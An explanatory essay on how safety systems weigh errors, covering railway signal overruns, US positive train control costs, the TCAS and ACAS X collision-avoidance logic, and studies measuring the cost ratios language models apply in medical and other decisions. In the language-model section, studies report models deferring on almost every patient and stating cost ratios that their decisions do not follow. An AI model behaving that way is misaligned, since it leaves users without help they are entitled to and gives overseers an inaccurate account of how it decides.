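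Engineers now also assess the risk at individual signals. According to ORR, Network Rail uses two tools for this. One estimates how often trains approach a signal at red, and the other assesses what could happen if a train passes it. Suppose trains approach one signal at red 20 times a day and another once a week, and that the first has a busy junction beyond it while the second has empty track. The first has 140 times as many opportunities for an overrun, and each overrun there is likely to do more harm, so equal overlaps would leave the two signals with very different risks.

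Network Rail (2020) sets out how its staff and contractors should carry out these assessments. *Overrun Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2025), from the rail industry's safety and standards body, RSSB, extends a common process to lines with signals in the driver's cab. RSSB requires train operators and others to take part because a new timetable or a different type of train can change the risk even when the signals stay the same.

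A risk assessment doesn't determine how much to spend on reducing the risk. British law requires railways to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which generally means they can reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law therefore gives safety more weight than cost, but doesn't specify how much more.

### Automatic braking and Britain's record

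The biggest change since 1968 has been automatic braking. After accidents in the late 1980s, the industry and government considered full automatic train protection, which supervises a train's speed continuously, for the whole network. They rejected it as unaffordable. The 1999 regulations instead required a cheaper system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which can brake a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Railways had to install it only at higher-risk signals and junctions.

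ORR reports an estimate that TPWS removed about 85% of the risk from signals passed at danger, at a fraction of the cost of full protection. A joint inquiry into train protection had expected TPWS to last ten years at most, but it is still in use. Some older equipment on trains is not fully fail-safe, because the driver gets no indication that the protection has gone if an antenna breaks.

Full protection also causes delay. In a doctoral thesis, *Optimisation of Automatic Train Protection Systems*, Woodland (2004) used models to show that adding it to ordinary lineside signals would significantly reduce a main line's capacity. Replacing those signals with instructions in the cab could raise capacity by up to 15%. Letting trains follow each other at a distance based on their current positions, instead of fixed sections of track, could raise it by up to 34%. Safety and punctuality therefore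 conflict less with some equipment, but that equipment costs more.

Woodland also considered letting trains follow each other even more closely, on the assumption that the train in front cannot stop instantly. This would raise main-line capacity by up to 3% but significantly increase the risk of collision, and Woodland judged that the risk undermined the case for it.

The European Train Control System (ETCS), which Britain is gradually introducing, sends instructions to a screen in the cab and brakes the train automatically if it is about to go too far. It relies on a figure for the train's braking ability, which staff enter before departure. If the figure is too low, the train brakes early, causing delay and reducing capacity, but if it is too high, the train may brake too late to stop safely. ORR says this is a particular concern for freight trains, whose make-up varies. Choosing the figure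 therefore involves the same two risks as setting an overlap.

No such system can stop a train that is sliding. At Salisbury in October 2021, a train slid past a red signal on very slippery rails and hit another, according to RAIL's *How the Mid Wales train collision has all the hallmarks of autumn* (2024). In October 2024 two trains collided near Talerddig in Wales, on a line with ETCS. One had run about 1,080 metres past a passing loop where it should have waited, much too far for an overlap of 200 or 300 yards to have been enough. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026), the official accident investigation, found that the rails were slippery, but not exceptionally so for October, and that problems with the train's sanding equipment, which should have improved the grip, contributed to the accident.

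ORR wrote in July 2025 that no one had died on the main line because of a signal passed at danger since the 1999 regulations came into force. This is hard to reconcile with Talerddig, where a passenger died, unless ORR excludes trains that slide past their limit on a line without lineside signals. Deaths have still been very rare, but trains passed 306 signals at danger in 2024–25, 6% more than the year before, according to *ORR, RAIB, RSSB Annual Health and Safety Reports 2024/25*, a summary by the rail union RMT.

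In mid-2026 a collision at Elstow, near Bedford, killed a train driver, Shaun Burton, and injured many others. HSM's *Rail safety must stay on track* (2026) reported in July that investigations were continuing, so it was too early to say whether signalling played a part.

### Positive train control: a stated price

The United States government published what automatic braking would cost before requiring it on railways. Positive train control (PTC) uses radio and onboard computers to stop a train before it hits another, goes too fast, enters a work zone or runs through points in the wrong position. Accident investigators had been asking for a similar system since a 1969 collision in Connecticut. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, reported to Congress in 1994 and 2004 that the safety benefits did not justify a requirement.

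On September 12, 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month, a new law required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on major lines that carried passengers or certain toxic materials. The Federal Railroad Administration then had to write detailed rules and analyze their costs and benefits. The table gives the 20-year totals from its *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), with future amounts discounted by 3% a year.

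| Cost or benefit | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 8,406 |
| Equipment beside the track | 2,903 |
| Equipment on trains | 1,614 |
| Central offices and development | 283 |
| **Total cost** | **13,206** |
| Deaths avoided | 269 |
| Injuries avoided | 204 |
| Property damage avoided | 159 |
| Delays, clean-up and other losses avoided | 42 |
| **Total safety benefit** | **674** |

The costs were almost 20 times the benefits. At a discount rate of 7%, the ratio was nearly 22. The FRA acknowledged that the costs would "far exceed" the benefits but said the law gave it no latitude.

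The Department of Transportation's guidance at the time valued a statistical life at about $6 million. At that value, the benefit from avoided deaths corresponds to roughly three lives a year. For the total benefit to equal the cost, the FRA would have had to value deaths and injuries about 27 times as highly, or about $165 million for each life saved. The requirement implies this value if safety was its only purpose and the estimates were right.

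GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a review by Congress's audit office, found that some of the data was up to ten years old and that the Federal Railroad Administration had not tested how uncertain the safety benefits were. GAO was not confident in the exact figures but agreed that the costs of positive train control outweighed its benefits. Only an enormous error would reverse that conclusion. Such an error could come from overlooking a rare disaster worse than any in the accident records, such as a large release of chlorine in a city. In 2005 a train accident that released chlorine in Graniteville, South Carolina, killed nine people and sent 554 to hospital.

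The FRA also left out possible business benefits. PTC might eventually help railroads save fuel and use their tracks more efficiently, which could attract freight from the roads, where accidents are more common. When the FRA included such gains in a separate calculation, benefits matched costs within 18 years at the 3% rate. But this result relied on disputed assumptions from its 2004 report and on further investment by the railroads. Railroad representatives told GAO that they already achieved some of these gains by other means. The FRA also warned that, in the early years, cautious braking software might reduce the number of trains a line could carry.

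Where the law left room for choice, the FRA weighed costs against risks. It allowed passenger railroads to exclude up to about 1,900 miles of track and relaxed the requirements on about 3,200 miles of low-risk freight line, which saved an estimated $127 million. In 2012, another rule removed about 10,000 miles from the requirement because the savings exceeded the expected harm from additional accidents. The average ratio of 20 to 1 therefore came from Congress, while the FRA used something closer to an ordinary valuation of life to decide which lines to leave out.

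Congress may have valued things that the analysis did not count, such as public confidence in trains or the belief that a railroad should not leave passengers exposed to one person's mistake. It may also have reacted to a recent and terrible accident. In a 2010 notice, the Federal Railroad Administration called the law a public policy decision that safety warranted the system "despite the implementation costs". The railroads bore most of those costs. In 2013, most of the railroads GAO interviewed expected to miss the deadline. Congress later extended it, and the railroads completed the system at the end of 2020.

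## Aircraft collision avoidance: from written rules to stated costs

Large airliners carry a device that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The current device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), follows rules that engineers wrote by hand over several decades. Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculates from a list of costs, such as those for a near collision and for an order to the pilots.

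Unlike a relay, both devices depend on pilots to carry out their orders. A needless action is an order given when the aircraft would have passed each other safely anyway, and a missed action is a failure to give an order in time to prevent a near collision. Pilots bear the harm from both errors, while passengers are exposed mainly to the harm from missed actions.

### How TCAS II decides

Collisions over San Diego in 1978, which killed 144 people, and Cerritos, California, in 1986, which killed 82, led Congress to require TCAS (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). Once a second, TCAS estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. Two jets 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. The estimate is misleading when one aircraft slowly overtakes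 another. If they are half a nautical mile apart and closing at 30 knots, the estimate is one minute, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also checks whether the aircraft are closer than a minimum distance.

TCAS compares the time with a threshold that generally rises with altitude. Slides by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, list thresholds of 20 to 48 seconds for the first warning, which only prompts pilots to look for traffic. TCAS gives an order later, and only if it also predicts too little vertical separation.

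To choose the order, TCAS assumes that both aircraft will otherwise fly straight, and that the pilots receiving the order will take five seconds to respond before accelerating to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It predicts the separation from climbing and from descending, favors a direction that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude, and picks the mildest order that gives enough separation. If the order comes 26 seconds before the aircraft pass, the pilots can climb or descend about 490 feet. At 15 seconds, they can move only about 210 feet. Waiting allows a better estimate of the other aircraft's path, but leaves less room to avoid it.

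The early orders are often needless. American pilots commonly pass each other with 500 feet of vertical separation while keeping the other aircraft in sight. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports one head-on case at 8,000 feet in which TCAS always issues an order at that separation. Encounters with 500 feet of vertical separation accounted for 51% of the orders recorded around US airports, and more than 80% of all orders came during normal operations.

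Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, reports that TCAS alerts so frequently during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch its orders off. A more sensitive threshold may therefore protect people less than its designers expect, because needless orders can lead pilots to miss necessary ones.

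### Patching the rules after accidents

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb descended on an air traffic controller's instructions. Reversing the other crew's order from descend to climb could have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules didn't allow a reversal in that situation.

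Version 7.1 added one. It also replaced the spoken order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" because some pilots had responded to the old order by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. Holland and colleagues say this version took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

Small changes took so long partly because the rules affected each other in ways engineers could not easily predict. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, 2010) add that TCAS contained rules "whose justification has been lost". They proposed that engineers instead agree on a model of how aircraft move and a measure of cost, and let a computer find the best rule for every situation.

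### From a cost table to a lookup table

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) shows how an early version worked. Both researchers were at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the method for the FAA. The paper describes each situation with five numbers: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time to closest approach, and the current order combined with the time left until the pilot responds. Dividing these into steps gives 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23, or about 8.7 million situations.

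The next ingredient is a probabilistic model of how the aircraft move. In this version, pilots who are not following an order make small random changes in vertical speed, and those who have received one obey after a fixed delay. The developers then assigned these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near collision | 1 |
| First order to climb or descend | 0.01 |
| Stronger order in the same direction | 0.009 |
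| Reversal of an order | 0.01 |
| Each second without an order | −0.0001 |

A near collision normally means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If an order always worked, these costs would justify giving one whenever the chance of a near collision was above 1%. That corresponds to a cost ratio of 99 in the threshold formula for fixed rules.

The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach, a method called dynamic programming. At that moment the cost is already known: 1 if the aircraft are too close and 0 if they are not. One second earlier, the computer considers each possible action, averages the costs of the situations that could follow, weighted by their probability, and adds the cost of the action itself:

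*J*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*).

Here *J* is the expected cost of action *a* in situation *s*, *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, and *V* is the cost of the best action in *s′*. The computer records the result for every action and moves back another second, until it reaches 40 seconds before closest approach. The calculation took less than a minute and produced a 263-megabyte table.

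Once a second, the onboard system estimates the aircraft's situation, looks up the cost of each action and picks the one with the lowest cost. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each action's cost over several situations the aircraft might be in.

### Ordering now or waiting

In one simulated encounter, the table gave an expected cost of 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for waiting and 0.020 for climbing. The system therefore ordered a descent, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart. The gap between descending and waiting was 0.001, equivalent to a 0.1% chance of a near collision. In the same encounter, TCAS ordered a climb 11 seconds earlier, then reversed it, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart.

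Waiting can be better when the aircraft are at almost the same altitude and either could end up above the other. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation ignores the small reward for each second without an order.

| | Order now | Wait five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of giving an order | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of reversing it | 30% | 3% |
| Chance of a near collision | 0.1% | 0.3% |
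| Expected cost with the costs above | 0.014 | 0.0093 |
| Expected cost if orders and reversals cost a tenth as much | 0.0023 | 0.0036 |

With the original costs, the system waits, even though this triples the risk of a near collision, because waiting will probably avoid a needless order or a reversal. With the lower costs, it gives the order immediately. Some engineers who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised to see the computed logic wait, since TCAS has no such delay.

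### What the simulations found

The developers ran TCAS and the new logic through the same simulated encounters. The table shows how the new logic performed relative to TCAS.

| Study | Near-collision risk | Orders | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011 | 98% lower | 31% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | 47% lower | 40% fewer | not given |
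| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | 59% lower | 50% or 59% fewer | about two-thirds fewer |

The 2011 result, 3 near collisions compared with 169 in a million encounters, is the least informative about real traffic because the simulated aircraft moved according to the same model the computer had used to build the table, and the encounters were deliberately difficult. The later studies used models based on radar records and replayed real encounters in which TCAS had given an order. Holland and colleagues give two figures for the reduction in orders, 59% in their summary and 50% in the detailed results.

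In 2013, TCAS reduced the risk of a near collision to 3.6% of the risk with no system, and ACAS X reduced it to 1.48%. More than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X came from near collisions that the system caused by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Orders to climb or descend fell by only 28%. Most of the other orders that disappeared were to level off or limit vertical speed, which is less disruptive.

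The 2012 version did worse than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, where it gave over a third more orders. The developers had not included these approaches in the model. They later created ACAS Xo, a version with a separate table for such approaches.

### How the developers chose the costs

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", while keeping the cost of an alert low compared with that of a near collision. They also suggest working backwards from a required level of safety to the alert cost that achieves it with the fewest orders, or from an acceptable number of orders to the alert cost that maximizes safety. According to the 2010 report, people may find it hard to think in relative costs.

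Holland and colleagues describe how, over fifteen months, the team computed nine versions, compared each with TCAS and changed the costs when it disliked the results. The first version reversed its orders nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the cost of a reversal, made the cost of any further reversal infinite, raised the cost of alerting and added a penalty for orders that differed greatly from what the aircraft was already doing.

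These costs are therefore design controls, which the team adjusted until the system behaved acceptably. The team made the cost of a second reversal infinite to rule out second reversals, not because it judged one to be worse than any number of collisions.

The original cost of an alert makes little sense as a valuation either. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the system's developers, fewer than one in ten near collisions would be an actual collision. Suppose one in a hundred is, and the two aircraft together carry 300 people. At the US government's $13.2 million per statistical life, the deaths in a collision would cost about $4 billion, so a near collision would cost $40 million on average. An order to climb or descend, at a hundredth of that, would cost $400,000. Needless orders do harm, including by reducing pilots'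 trust in the system, but it's hard to believe anyone thought each one was as bad as losing $400,000.

### How far the values became explicit

The cost table made the tradeoff easier to examine. An engineer who wanted fewer reversals could raise one number, recompute the table and see how the risk of collision changed. But much of the judgement lay in the targets the team used to evaluate the results. ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure, so the old rules, including those whose reasons nobody remembered, set the minimum standard for the new system. That requirement was flexible in practice, since the 2013 version strengthened its orders 6% more often than TCAS did.

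The team also focused more on near collisions that the system caused than on those it failed to prevent. Many people would agree that causing harm is worse, but the published cost table assigns both a cost of 1.

The model's assumptions also affect the tradeoff. In the model behind the 2011 version, pilots always took five seconds to react to an order. A new order in the last five seconds before a collision could therefore only add to the cost, so the system gave none. Because a real pilot might react sooner, the developers changed the model of pilots' reactions and left the costs unchanged.

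A better guide to the accepted tradeoff would be the number of extra orders needed to prevent one more near collision when the alert cost is lowered slightly. That number would be 100, as the table implies, if near collisions and orders were the only costs and the model were exact. With the extra penalties and real traffic, it could be quite different. In more realistic simulations in 2011, alert costs of 0.01 and 0.1 both produced fewer near collisions than TCAS, so doing better than TCAS was not enough to determine which cost to use.

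Katz and colleagues say the balance should meet the needs of regulators, equipment makers, pilot associations and others, and that researchers can infer these groups' preferences by asking them to compare outcomes. Controllers' unions and airlines also sit on the committees that write the standards. Passengers, who have the most to lose in a collision, depend largely on regulators to represent them.

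### Checking millions of situations

Nobody can judge whether a table with millions of entries is safe by reading it. Engineers plot slices of it that show the best action at each altitude difference and time, then look for anything odd. They also run simulations, but if the chance of a near collision is one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a more targeted method, in which a learning program searches for the most likely ways that ACAS X prototypes could fail.

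Mathematical proof can cover every case, but only under stated assumptions. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found that existing tools for analysing probabilistic systems had shortcomings when applied to ACAS X. Checking the table entries is not enough because, as *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) explains, the system interpolates between them and then applies further rules. Some of these rules add costs during the flight, for example to discourage a descent close to the ground.

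Adding a variable with 20 possible values makes a table 20 times larger. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also order turns, and the part that does so uses seven variables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). Researchers have compressed the tables into neural networks, but they then have to check that the network still gives sensible orders and, for example, never tells a drone to descend towards an aircraft directly below it.

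Test flights revealed problems that had not appeared in simulations. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters, tested the system in ordinary US airspace for nine months, and then adjusted its traffic warnings and tracking. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every order they give, so regulators and researchers can count needless orders in service.

### Certification and current use

RTCA, the US body that develops aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018. The FAA has since issued a technical standard for manufacturers of ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners. As of October 2025, the rules still required TCAS, and Katz and colleagues expected the two systems to operate side by side for a long time.

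Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, down nearly a hundredfold from 1970. TCAS accounts for only part of this drop, because air traffic control also improved. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended. The jet was coming in to land, and TCAS doesn't issue instructions close to the ground. Its developers had raised the cutoff altitude after early trials with airline pilots. Katz and colleagues argue that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters.

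## Measuring the tradeoffs that language models make

The cost table in ACAS X shows how the system weighs a near collision against a needless order. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply to the text it receives, has no such table, so researchers have to infer how heavily it weighs one bad outcome against another from its choices. An outsider would have to do the same with a hospital that never recorded why it treats some patients and not others.

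### Why there is no threshold to read

If a bank's rule blocks a card when the fraud score is above 950, anyone who reads the rule can see the threshold. A language model's answer comes from billions of numbers acting together on the whole request, and none of them is the threshold. The answer can change with the wording of the request or with how much reasoning the model writes out first. It can also change from one attempt to the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random.

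Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured the effect of this randomness in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs of the same model can therefore start from different probabilities before they weigh any harms.

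As with the doctor in the earlier cancer example, a model's decision alone doesn't show whether it misjudged the risk or weighs the harms unusually. To tell which, we need to know the probability the model based its decision on.

### Fitting costs to a model's choices

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described a patient to a model and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked for a decision, which could be yes, no or a deferral. They then searched for the penalties that best explained the decisions, given the probabilities. Economists call this "revealed preference" because it infers what someone values from what they choose.

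If *p* is the stated probability of disease, the three choices have these expected costs:

- yes: (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive
- no: *p* × the cost of a false negative
- defer: the cost of deferring, whatever *p* is

A strict threshold would have the model always take the cheapest option. Real choices are messier, so the method assumes that cheaper options are only more likely:

*P*(*a*) = exp(−*L*(*a*)) / Σ exp(−*L*(*a′*)).

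Here *L*(*a*) is the expected cost of option *a*, and the sum covers all three options. Each option gets a weight that shrinks quickly as its cost rises, and its share of the total weight is the chance that the model picks it.

Suppose a false positive costs 5, a false negative 10 and a deferral 1 (invented figures). The formula then predicts the following.

| Stated chance of disease | Cost of yes | Cost of no | Cost of deferring | Predicted choices: yes / no / defer |
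|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1% / 62% / 37% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 7% / 11% / 82% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 62% / 0% / 38% |

With a third option, deferring, there are two thresholds instead of one. "No" is best when the probability of a positive is below 10%, "yes" is best above 80%, and deferring is best in between. An observer who saw a model switch at those two points could infer that it treats deferring as a tenth as bad as a false negative and a fifth as bad as a false positive, which makes a false negative twice as bad as a false positive.

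The fitting does this for hundreds of noisy decisions at once, by finding the costs that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because doubling all three costs and the assumed randomness would predict exactly the same choices.

### How consistent the decisions are

The study used four medical questions: whether adults had structural heart disease or diabetes, whether children had a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. The adult cases came from hospital records and a US health survey, and clinicians specified the probabilities used for the child and infant cases. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lowest expected loss, given its own stated probability and three different sets of losses.

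| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after adding its own probability to the prompt | Costs the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 54.8% |

One set of costs therefore explains about three-fifths to four-fifths of the decisions under the ordinary prompt. That is well above the one-third expected from random choices among three options, but it would be too inconsistent for a protective relay, which would soon be taken out of service if it ignored its setting a quarter of the time.

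High consistency is not always a good sign either, because a model that always defers is perfectly consistent but doesn't help a doctor, and its choices reveal very little about how it weighs the other two errors. On diabetes, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 98.6% consistency, probably because it deferred on almost every patient. Some models deferred this often under the ordinary prompt, which drove the fitted penalty for deferring close to zero.

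Adding the model's own probability to the prompt made its decisions more consistent, but it also changed the costs implied by those decisions. The models deferred less, as if deferring now had a higher cost, although the patients were the same. The researchers checked this by predicting how much total harm would fall if they gave each model the correct probability and its costs did not change. These predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the real results (−0.26), while predictions that used costs fitted to the new decisions had a correlation of 0.75. A fitted cost ratio therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and anyone who rewrites the prompt should measure it again.

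### The costs a model states

The last column of the table comes from asking each model for the costs directly. The answers predicted its decisions poorly, and asking about a specific patient instead of the disease in general made little difference overall. All the models tended to state a higher ratio of false negative to false positive costs than their decisions implied, so the stated figures exaggerated how much weight the decisions gave to avoiding missed disease.

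Yamin and colleagues treat the answers as reports of the models' own costs, but the prompt asked what the costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A doctor might sincerely answer that a missed cancer is fifty times as bad as a needless biopsy and still order biopsies as if the ratio were ten. The mismatch is real, but some of it may be a gap between an ideal and a habit rather than a failure to describe the habit. In either case, asking a model for its cost ratio does not replace measuring it.

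### Stating a cost ratio in the prompt

A model with an unsuitable default ratio can be told which ratio to use, but this worked only partly in the May study. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short or went too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, which the researchers defined as moving 80% to 120% of the way there. DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

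Newer models do better. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) returned to an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, in which the consumer service sent only 48% of emergency cases to an emergency department. The paper tested six newer or related models at three reasoning levels each, with stated ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. The DeepSeek V4 models did so when they could reason first, but they and GPT-5-mini barely responded to the ratios with little or no reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes.

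The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. Telling that model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by about half, with no increase in needless referrals. If the instruction had only lowered the model's threshold for referral, needless referrals should have risen too, so its default threshold was probably too high and its decisions inconsistent. The evidence is also weaker than the main test's 64 emergencies would suggest. Each patient story came in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex, so there were probably only four different emergencies.

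Smolin and Wilder found the same link with capability outside medicine. Besides screening for kidney disease, they asked nine models to identify the werewolf in a party game and to predict the results of social science experiments. They phrased each decision as a probability threshold, a ratio of costs and a bet, which should all lead to the same choice. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the instructed threshold in all three forms. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was a bet. That could be ordinary caution about gambling, but it means that the same ratio produces different thresholds depending on how someone phrases it.

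In older models that anyone can download, the response to stated costs can be almost unrelated to their meaning. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 by having them classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. Raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should produce more "high" answers, and raising the cost of a false alarm by the same amount should produce more "low" answers. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording showed both effects. Both involved larger models and the original wording, and these models failed the test when the researchers paraphrased it. In eight of the other ten combinations, the answers depended mainly on the size of the number, regardless of which error it described.

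Liu and colleagues could also tell from the models' internal activity which error the prompt had called worse, although in the early stages this partly reflected the different words in the prompts. The models contained this information, but it usually failed to steer their answers correctly. They had to answer without reasoning first, so the result is more of a concern for small and old models than for current ones.

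### Training models to apply the costs

Some organizations can't use the most capable models because their data has to stay on site or each decision has to be cheap. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train six small models to apply stated costs for such organizations. In one case, a university adviser must decide whether to support a struggling student. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the adviser should act when the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%.

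Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. Mentioning the payoffs also shifted the stated probability by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the facts of the case had not changed. This is a separate mistake from applying the wrong threshold. For example, the harm of missing a student who will drop out is a reason to act at a lower probability, but it doesn't make the student more likely to drop out.

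The researchers trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the decisions that followed from them. When the training included the written-out calculation, the three best models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases on familiar kinds of problem. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, but less so to new ways of describing the payoffs. With these new descriptions, three of the trained models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply told to reason step by step.

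They also tested prompts that left out a cost. Engineers have to choose a threshold before they can put a threshold relay into service, but a language model will usually give an answer even if no one has told it how bad each error is. Without reasoning, the untrained models correctly identified which cost was missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. The best arrangement used two trained models, one to check that the prompt gave both costs and another to decide. It handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly for five of the six models.

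"Correctly" here means in line with the model's own probability. A model that wrongly gives a student a 2% chance of dropping out, and therefore withholds support, still counts as deciding correctly.

### Whether the stated probabilities are the real ones

All these fitted ratios depend on the models' stated probabilities. Suppose a model acts whenever its stated probability is above 10%, which gives a ratio of 9. If its decisions follow an internal estimate twice as high as the stated one, its actual threshold is 20% and the ratio is 4.

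The May study found that random errors in the stated probabilities had little effect on the fitted ratios. Noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average moved the median ratios under the ordinary prompt by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers per patient moved them by less than 2%. But neither check would detect a model that consistently understates the probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides direct evidence that models' decisions contained information about a patient's diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out. This gap seems to be smaller in stronger models. For the best ones, Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability predicted the model's other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined.

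A stated probability can also accurately reflect the model's estimate and still be wrong about patients. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues found that the models ranked patients well. Given one emergency and one ordinary case, the models they compared most closely gave the emergency a higher probability at least 95% of the time. But most models' probabilities did not match how often emergencies occurred.

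This may explain why GPT-5-mini caught only 42% of emergencies on the larger set of cases, even though all the models, measured against their own probabilities, put more weight on missed emergencies than on needless referrals by default. Its probabilities may have been too low. A model that refers patients when it puts the probability of an emergency above 20% has a fitted ratio of 4, but if half of the patients at that level are real emergencies, the ratio based on real outcomes is 1. The fitted ratio helps a developer find out what went wrong, while the ratio based on outcomes describes the harm to patients.

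### Setting the threshold outside the model

Another way around the problem is to take the decision away from the model. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studied models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, so that the user can set a threshold. The tasks included blocking harmful requests and discarding irrelevant documents. In uncertain cases, the system had to take the cautious option, such as blocking the request.

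The user starts from a risk budget, for example that at most 15% of the requests the system allows may be harmful. The researchers compared three ways to turn the budget into a threshold:

| Method | Settings in which the errors exceeded the budget | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a true probability | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Pick the threshold that works best on a sample of known cases | 51.7% | 1.17 |
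| Accept a threshold only if a statistical test supports it | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The percentages exclude settings where a method found no threshold or allowed nothing through. Treating scores as probabilities could let through far too many harmful requests. With a budget of 15%, 60.9% of the requests one model allowed were harmful. The method could also be needlessly strict. On another set of requests, a model called Jev allowed 68.7% of the harmless ones under this first method and 96.8% under the third, staying within the budget both times.

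With a 5% budget, the statistical test found no acceptable threshold in 37 of 47 combinations of model and task, so the system had to block everything in those cases. Strict budgets need a lot of data. At the study's confidence level of 90%, a 5% budget requires at least 45 allowed cases with no errors, and a 0.1% budget would require about 2,300.

A risk budget also implies a judgment about how many times worse a missed harm is than a needless block. The cases a system lets pass put a ceiling on that ratio, so someone who uses up a 15% budget is treating a missed harm as at most 5.7 times as bad as a needless block. With a 5% budget, the ceiling is 19. The budget is at least written down, but a person who chooses 15% because it sounds strict may not realize what it implies.

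### Value choices in everyday tasks

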